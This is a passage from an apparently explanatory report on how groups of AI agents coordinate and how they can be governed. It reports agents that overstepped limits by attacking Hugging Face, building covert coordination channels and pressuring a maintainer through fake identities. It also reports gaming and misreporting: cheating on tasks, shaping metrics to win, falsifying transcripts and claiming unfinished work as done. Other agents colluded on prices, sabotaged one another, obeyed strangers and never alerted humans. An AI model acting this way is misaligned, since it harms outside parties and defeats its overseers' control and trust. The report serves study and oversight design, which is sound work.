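The limits may also be much higher for newer models. A follow-up paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority force held steady or rose as the groups grew. A steady force still limits group size, but the threshold rises so slowly that a β of 5 would be enough for about 22,000 agents.

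Agents find it much easier to agree on a letter than to complete a procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons, and had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers and vote to stop. No agent cared which number won and none was a saboteur, yet only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. Success fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16, mostly because groups ran out of time. Merely warning agents that saboteurs might be present cut the better model's success from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

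Both models were small, and the larger did far better, so stronger models might solve the problem by themselves. Ordinary software can also help. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restored agreement in fully connected groups by adding a classical algorithm that discards extreme proposals before an agent responds to them.

### Conventions that form in pairs

Agents in a market seldom see what everyone else has chosen. For this reason, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. In the main tests, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters, and each agent remembered only its last five meetings. The prompt never mentioned a group, but with three of the four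 models, the agents settled on a single letter within 15 rounds.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. Given only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose each letter about half the time in their first two meetings. In the third meeting, an agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match its partner both times chose M 85 percent of the time. An agent that had played Q, then M, and also failed both times chose Q only 45 percent of the time. These differences compounded over repeated meetings, and groups came to favor M. Testing one agent's first choice would not have revealed this bias.

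Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what their training data said about such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team responds that all the models it questioned answered as if they had a single partner. If each agent had kept its first successful choice, as makes sense with a single partner, different pairs would have stuck to different letters. Some Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned a convention they had already reached.

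The reply makes it unlikely that the agents followed a memorized script, although their habits may still have come from training text. That possibility matters a great deal for using agents to study human society, but less for governing them, because they would adopt the convention either way, unless they faced a dispute unlike anything in their training text.

### How size turns a leaning into a certainty

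*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as these groups grow. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers its last five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups far larger than was practical to run with real models. They checked that the simulations matched groups of real models.

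The study tested four models on eleven pairs of words. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". Single agents of all four models showed about equal preference for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

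Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A developer who tested groups of ten would see each word win sometimes, and could miss that a group of 1,000 always chooses the same word. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. There were exceptions, such as large Llama groups that never settled on either "old" or "young".

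Agents in the two experiments had different information, so these results don't necessarily contradict the finding that large groups struggle to agree. In the majority-following test, the list of opinions grew with the group, while in the naming game an agent sees only five past meetings, whatever the group's size. A few lucky early matches can make the less favored word win in a small group, but in a large group they average out.

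Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between the group's choice and its members' preferences, not a conflict with human values. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a convention that always comes out the same in large groups is not a norm, because it could not have turned out differently. On that view, whoever chooses the model for a large group also chooses many of its conventions, probably without knowing it.

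### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a settled convention could survive opposition. They added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the share was about 25 percent.

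*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar spread. Seven of the twelve models tested had a measurable tipping point, all outside the human range of 21 to 25 percent. Two tipped at 20 percent and five at 30 percent or more. In two other models, no share tested overturned the convention. Experience with human groups is therefore a poor guide to how easily an informal rule among agents can be overturned.

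Temporary pressure can have lasting effects. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues repeated the majority-following test with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, and added a term to the formula for the model's own leaning:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here h is positive if the model leans toward the first opinion. When β is large and h is small, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject. Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always came to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 45 of the 50 started out supporting "biological sex classification", nearly every group ended up unanimously supporting it. Gemma groups could get stuck this way on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

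The researchers also gave a Gemma group 35 extra agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. The group kept the opinion these agents had imposed. When the topic was renewable energy versus fossil fuels, on which the model's own preference was much stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

The results of this test suggest that removing a manipulator may not undo the manipulation. If a seller's agents persuade a marketplace to accept a bad rule, the rule could remain after the marketplace expels the seller. However, the agents in the test only name an opinion, so the results do not show that they would act on one.

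### When the group drowns out the member who knows

These tests of conformity had no right answer, but agents also follow majorities that are plainly wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a version of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to match a group. AI models judged the length of lines perfectly when alone, but began to make mistakes when told that others had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more often when the others were called "scientists" or "judges" than when they were called "kids" or "chatbots".

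Anthropic tested a less obvious form of the problem, in which a group could find the right answer only if its members shared what they individually knew. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then each agent voted. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew showed the other was better.

Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models tested were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups failed because members did not share what they knew or could not persuade the others.

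Making agents more skeptical would not solve this, because it would also make them less willing to believe the one member with the decisive fact. More skepticism would have helped the Sonnet models in another Anthropic test, where an agent had to make decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed about 85 percent accurate.

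The main difficulty with governing by imitation is that a thousand agents can adopt the same misreading of an order just as they can adopt a date format, by copying one another without a vote. An agent that has adopted the misreading cannot judge it independently, and a jury of similar models may share the error before it reviews the case.

### When copies make the same move

Copies of one model can act alike even without seeing one another's choices. When 30 of Anthropic's agents began work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which cut their earnings.

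Identical choices do the most harm when agents need the same resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent wrote a program that retried up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Those figures show how quickly agents can turn a shortage into a breakdown when each makes the same sensible-looking choice. Anthropic reports them for a single run with no human group for comparison, so they do not show how much worse agents are than people. A simple limit on requests would probably have left every agent better off. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on such limits, but says this would depend on their instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

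Communication can help identical agents divide their work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built tools and specialized, and when running on the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws. Agents working separately searched a narrower set of files with about a quarter of the computing effort and found 21. Within those files, the two methods were about equally efficient, but both found only 12 of the same flaws.

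Agents that depended on one another's work had more trouble. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. Much of the code written by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents conflicted and never entered the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still combined most of their changes. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

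### Prices that match without a private channel

Sellers that think alike may also find it easy to stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10, and told them to maximize their own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price is close to 10. Agents with a private channel began discussing cooperation in the first round and agreed on minimum prices by the third. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

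Anthropic describes both cases as collusion. The evidence is weaker for the second, because sellers in fierce competition would also end up at the same price, and Anthropic does not say how far above 10 the matching prices were. Collusion is still plausible there, because the firms in the Cournot experiments also moved toward dividing the market without exchanging messages. A marketplace that only banned private messages between sellers could therefore miss much of the collusion, so it would have to monitor prices too.

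### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model tasks that they could not all complete. It told each copy to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling it about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

Each of the 120 episodes per model lasted up to four hours and could end in one of four ways. One agent could shut the others out by force, all but one could withdraw, all three could agree to a truce, or the conflict could remain unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

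The truce rate measures only how the episodes ended. The Mythos models often shut the other agents out first and reversed this later. In many successful episodes, the agents apologized, repaired the damage and asked a human to step in. Asking a human helps only if some human has authority over all three agents.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a tournament to see which programming language made the program perform best. In the case Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favor Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

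The agents made a rule, judged a dispute and complied with the result without being forced. But a contestant had shaped the test, and no outsider checked it. If the three agents had worked for different companies, two of those companies would have lost their projects under a rule they had never seen.

### Groups with several models and owners

Almost all of these groups consisted of copies of one model. In mixed groups, some models may have more influence. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention took over. If markets work the same way, the company with the strongest agents could set conventions for everyone else without holding office or winning a vote.

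Mixing models also restores only some independence among agents. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across their 100 topics. The similarity was strongest within a model family, but it also appeared between models from different companies. Five models from five companies are probably more varied than five copies of one model, but they may still make the same mistake.

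Rival owners could also exploit imitation. An agent responds to the opinions it sees, so an owner can make a view look popular by entering many copies of an agent or by having a few agents post constantly. Rules that form by imitation therefore need the same protection against false identities as rules that agents vote on.

De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards to his test should make coordination easier. That is plausible when everyone gains from agreement, as with a date format. The café's and roaster's agents could both learn from other traders to write the day first, and neither owner would have a reason to object. But each owner gains from a different answer about who should pay for a late delivery, and can instruct its agents to hold out for that answer. In the naming game, committed agents could keep a group from agreeing even when they were too few to convert it.

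## What groups of agents have done outside the laboratory

The experiments described so far could not harm anyone outside them. In July 2026, however, agents in two cybersecurity tests acted on the open internet against companies and people who had no part in the tests. Other researchers have deliberately given agents real email accounts and online tools, then watched what the agents did over weeks or months. One such case can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

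### How 1,200 isolated agents became a group

OpenAI's ExploitGym test measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found an unplanned channel for leaving one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI analyzing about 1,300 transcripts.

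OpenAI ran every agent in the group. About 95 percent used an internal research model, and nearly all the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to cheat, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject dishonest answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

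### The group's own rules

The group developed its own rules within days, without being given any. Agents chose names, labelled their messages as questions, requests or results, and posted HOLD to make others wait or VETO to block a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

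The conventions sometimes worked well. In one team, only one agent was allowed to write to a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and replaced the file after nobody objected. The first agent returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. A hold worked only if others respected it, and OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause.

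One agent became a leader without being elected. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all work assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received orders that originated with it.

METR noticed no free-riding, although theory predicts it among selfish agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They sacrificed less than it seems, because coordinators looked for volunteers with little working time left, and many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

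### Why agents joined and none told a person

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in.

Agents rarely joined only because of their peers. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The categories overlapped, and METR did not check the results in detail.

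The agents had probably also begun to misbehave before they met. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have given an excuse and better tools to agents already willing to cheat. The 90 percent figure is similarly limited because the 533 agents exclude any that found the board and promptly left.

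The group's approval could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to do unauthorized harm, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But when one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first complied. Both agents were using a computer that the group had broken into, and the attack continued after the veto.

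A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But there is no evidence that any agent stopped the group or reported it to a person. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling someone. Some concluded that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and others raised the problem on the message board instead.

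The search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found the model unreliable as an analyst and could not rule out that it was deceptive, so the search may have missed some attempts. But if a report had reached OpenAI's staff, the company's own account would probably have mentioned it.

Anderson connects the incident to the proof that agents can accept correction individually but not as a group. The incident doesn't test that result, because many of these agents were already breaking rules individually.

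### The warnings that people missed

People had several chances to stop the group, as OpenAI's account and OpenAI's longer technical report show.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's significance |
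| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to test agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found intruders in its systems | It shut them out and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
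| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents | It began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized the agents were its own. Hugging Face could not identify the agents' owner from the evidence it had, and OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, did not know about the intrusion. The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because the agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of them, apparently as tests.

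OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the system that monitors agents' reasoning was not running. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert is also not enough if staff misjudge it, as they did on 27 June.

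OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT and found that their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI's public products behave.

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", locked away the research model and delayed some of its training. A public interest law group then sued, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks a court to prevent further hacking, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California also sued in November, and OpenAI responded that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face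 attack by its AI agents*). It was obvious which company to sue because one company owned all the agents. If the 700 attackers had belonged to dozens of companies, the plaintiffs would first have had to work out which agents did what.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

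In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. This resembles a Sybil attack, except that the target was a person instead of a reputation system.

The evidence of group behavior is weaker here than in the OpenAI case. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Anderson describes the agents as coordinating while they pressured the maintainer, but AISI attributes most of the activity to a single agent.

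Again, people had to discover what the agents were doing. The maintainer caught the malicious code, and AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behavior began. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It later contacted the people affected and said it had found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI took responsibility for its part in the incident. It had allowed internet access, switched off some of the models' safety filters and, in some runs, accidentally made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Anthropic, which developed Mythos 5, published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report. AISI could stop the runs and change the test, but only Anthropic could retrain Mythos 5.

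### Why the rates disagree

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 AISI runs (21 percent). By contrast, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four break-ins to outside systems. The scan did not include AISI's runs.

The two rates differ so much largely because they cover different situations. AISI tested agents on a hard challenge with internet access and reduced safeguards, while in most of Anthropic's transcripts the agent probably had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone. The café could not use either rate to predict how often a roaster's sales agent will misbehave. The scan looked for break-ins, so it does not measure how often agents organize one another.

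### Agents that obey strangers

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for ways to make six AI agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, its own virtual computer and an email account, and could talk with other agents and people in a group chat.

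Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which they found a problem. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent disabled its own email program to keep a secret, without properly checking that it had deleted the secret. Several agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not.

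It is often unclear who should be held responsible for such failures. Suppose a stranger tells an agent to delete its owner's files, and it does. The stranger gave the order, but the owner gave the agent access to the files, the model's developer trained it to be helpful, and OpenClaw's designers let it act on messages from other people, so each can blame another. Shapira and colleagues treat responsibility for this kind of harm as an unresolved question. In their own study, responsibility was clear because the researchers ran the agents and caused the failures on purpose.

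The agents also resisted five attacks, including requests to send forged emails and tamper with data. In one case, two agents rejected an attempt at manipulation, but Kozobarich notes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that both had relied on the same sign of identity, which may have been compromised. They wrongly treated their agreement as independent confirmation.

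### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site that only AI agents may join, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. The number of independent members may be much smaller, because one owner can register many agents.

It is also unclear how much of the conversation on Moltbook came from the agents themselves. Shapira and colleagues did not study Moltbook's posts, but they found that people initiated most of the actions of their own OpenClaw agents. The agents seldom used the features that let them act unprompted, even when told to be autonomous, and the researchers had to set up their access to Moltbook by hand. A post there may therefore reflect an owner's instruction, and a rule that agents appear to adopt may have come from a few people. To study the site as a society of agents, researchers would first have to separate the posts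 that people requested from those they didn't.

### More than a year in the AI Village

The AI Village provides a longer record of ordinary cooperation. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, started the Village with four agents working two hours a day, and by August 2026 it had 27 working eight hours a day. The agents run on models from several companies and share a group chat, documents and email. They work toward a common goal for one to three weeks at a time, and sometimes choose individual goals.

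Much of this work is peaceful and useful. Kozobarich, who observed the Village as an outsider, reports that the agents ran a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. They expected people to distrust an AI-run campaign, so they used official donation links and public receipts. The agents usually accept corrections from humans, and they often catch their own mistakes within a session by checking their action logs.

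Agents also tend to replace work with procedure. During the fundraiser, they put more effort into proving that it was genuine than into finding donors, partly because rules restricted whom they could contact. Kozobarich compares this to an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents expanded a 200-word constitution to almost 10,000 words and spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

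The Village was worse at judging its members. In one game, agents secretly rolled a die each day, and any that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the group's code. DeepSeek claimed to see a hidden egg message in the irregular spacing of GPT-5's code. There was no message, but the group voted GPT-5 out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted to being a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but the denial still led others to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologized.

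Human correction did not always change the agents' decisions. The group expelled Claude Code after a technical failure, and the next day an administrator explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the expulsion stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". AI Digest had the power to overrule them.

The agents also misled outsiders. They offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and it politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, then exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Recipients would have had to ask Heifer to find out that this was false.

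## Tests of public records, sanctions and record keepers

In the Hugging Face break-in, each company held only part of the evidence. Public records are meant to solve this problem, and website security has relied on them for years. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues reported four studies of how a public record affects a simulated town of AI agents.

### How a public record works

Suppose the roaster's agent promises to deliver 18 bags of coffee by 7 March. It writes the promise as an entry and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the roaster holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the roaster cannot disown the promise without claiming that someone stole its key.

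A signature protects one entry but does not reveal whether somebody removed another, so a record also needs hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the roaster changes "7 March" to "3 July" in entry 40, that entry no longer matches the hash stored in entry 41. Correcting the stored hash would change entry 41's own hash, so the roaster would have to rewrite every later entry too.

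A roaster that controls the whole log can rewrite all of it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents, acknowledges that only a hash stored elsewhere would expose a complete rewrite. Outsiders therefore need to keep their own copy of a recent hash.

They also need a quick way to check a single entry in a very long log. A Merkle tree provides one by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single "root" hash covers the whole log. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example with seven entries. To check the fourth entry, a reader hashes it and combines the result with the hash of the third entry, then with the hash that covers entries one and two, and finally with the hash that covers entries five to seven. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. The reader needs only three hashes from the log keeper.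 Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). *Right to History* (2026) cites a log of 80 million events that needs only 3 KB of proof.

A reader can use the same tree to check that the log keeper has only added entries to the log. If the café saved the root when the log had four entries and the log now has seven, the log keeper sends it the hash that covers entries five to seven. The café combines this hash with its saved root, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

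A dishonest log keeper could still maintain two internally consistent logs and show one to the café and the other to everyone else. Security engineers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues leave the problem to other mechanisms and advise readers to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers can detect a split view by comparing roots. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that network equipment collect the signed roots that pass through it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes "witnesses" that each confirm the root they have seen, so a reader can require confirmation from, for example, five of eight witnesses. Witnesses can confirm that everyone sees the same promise from the roaster, but they don't check whether the roaster has the coffee.

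### A public record that nobody read

Web browsers already depend on records of this kind. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate from a certification authority stating that the server belongs to the owner of the web address. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack led engineers to create Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. Many browsers now refuse a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two logs.

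The owner of an address can discover a false certificate by checking the logs, but the logs do not stop an authority from issuing one. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company, without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

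Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. Its system did not raise alerts for numeric addresses, filtered out too little noise and did not cover all of its domains. Staff then misjudged two private reports before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused them.

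Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1 do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. Certificate Transparency works best where browsers reject unlogged certificates. In a marketplace for agents, the agents would similarly need to refuse to act on a promise until it is in the record.

### What a record leaves out

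Even a record that nobody has altered can leave out some acts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (nothing is missing). In one of its examples, an agent's signed log passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have left one out, or a person may have used its account.

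Zhao proves that this weakness is general. If two histories differ only in a forbidden act that the agent did not record, the agent's log is the same in both, so nobody who reads only that log can conclude that the agent obeyed the rules. One authenticated breach, however, is enough to disprove a claim that the agent always obeyed.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem on real software. The program that connects a model to its tools, called a harness, usually writes the only record of what the agent did. The researchers made a harness falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check. The researchers kept a separate ledger outside the harness, which logged the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started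 and the files it changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's record exposed the falsehood in all 28 runs.

In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also revealed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had itself dropped replies from its record in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

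A complete record therefore depends on a second writer that the first cannot control. Two companies that trade with each other already have a second writer for their messages. If the café's agent signs a receipt for every message the roaster's agent sends, the roaster cannot later drop one unnoticed. But the café cannot record what happens in the roaster's warehouse.

A signed entry such as "18 bags shipped" may also be false. Dai and colleagues built a similar case, in which software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The part of the ledger that logged the model's messages stored the false result. The other part logged the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, and this revealed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide. In the coffee example, the equivalent of the exit code would be an entry from the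 carrier that collected the bags.

Records also do not reveal motives. Zhao notes that even complete records would not show what a person understood or intended when approving an agent's email.

### Signing actions and refusing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their town as a smaller version of Emergence World, the simulation by Akkil and colleagues in which complaints to the police had no effect. The town had the original ten roles but only 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. Every agent ran on a Grok model, which the researchers chose as a worst case. Agents could commit crimes by punching, intimidating, stealing or setting fires. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour and died if it stayed out of energy for ten hours. The four studies included 79 runs in total.

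The record used CoordX, a protocol for sharing signed entries without a central server. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes how a group adopts a "type", a short public document with the rules for its record. Each party's own software then applies those rules to every entry. In the town, the software could refuse a forbidden action before it took effect. Similarly, in the IETF's *RFC 9943 SCITT Architecture* (2026), a service checks that a signed statement about a product in a supply chain meets a policy before recording it.

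In the first study, the researchers ran each version of the town three times.

| Treatment of crimes | Average crimes per run | Range | Towns that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record and no enforcement | 12.3 | 0–33 | 2 of 3 |
| Every action signed, no enforcement | 8.7 | 3–20 | 1 of 3 |
| Every action signed, crimes refused | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |

Signing alone changed little, since the difference between 12.3 and 8.7 is small compared with the variation between runs under identical rules. Refusal stopped all 87 attempted crimes, 73 of which were by Anchor, the role instructed to provoke conflict.

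One of the three towns without crime still collapsed, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues defined as ending with fewer than five agents alive. Only three of its agents survived. The others ran out of energy, as many agents had in the original simulation, and a rule against violence could not prevent those deaths.

The researchers also tried giving each town a fixed quota for each crime, which the software enforced. In one run, the agents used up their quota for intimidation and moved on to punching. Banning only the most common offense can shift agents to a worse one.

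The zero in the table follows from the design, because agents could commit a crime only by calling one of four tools, and the software blocked all four. Honest agents had no legitimate need for those tools. A roaster that takes the café's money and ships nothing uses no forbidden tool, so its marketplace would need another form of prevention, such as a mediator that holds the payment.

Refusal can also fail when two agents act at once, because a CoordX rule can check an entry only against earlier ones. If two of the roaster's agents each sell the same 18 bags at the same moment, the software may admit both sales. It can mark them as conflicting, but it does not choose between them.

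### Whether punishment worked

The second study compared having the software refuse crimes with punishing agents after they committed them. To give agents a reason to offend, the researchers awarded 80 points of Influence for a punch or an act of intimidation, and Influence raised an agent's pay for work. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and an offender was penalized as soon as a report was proven. Across five runs of each condition, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 when proof came from witnesses, 260 when it came from the record, and none when the software refused crimes.

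This was a poor test of punishment because agents had to walk to the police station to report anything. They reported only 16 percent of crimes in the witness condition and 4 percent in the record condition. The third study changed that one rule so that agents could report from anywhere.

| Third study, five runs per condition | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
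| Reports | 50 | 39 |
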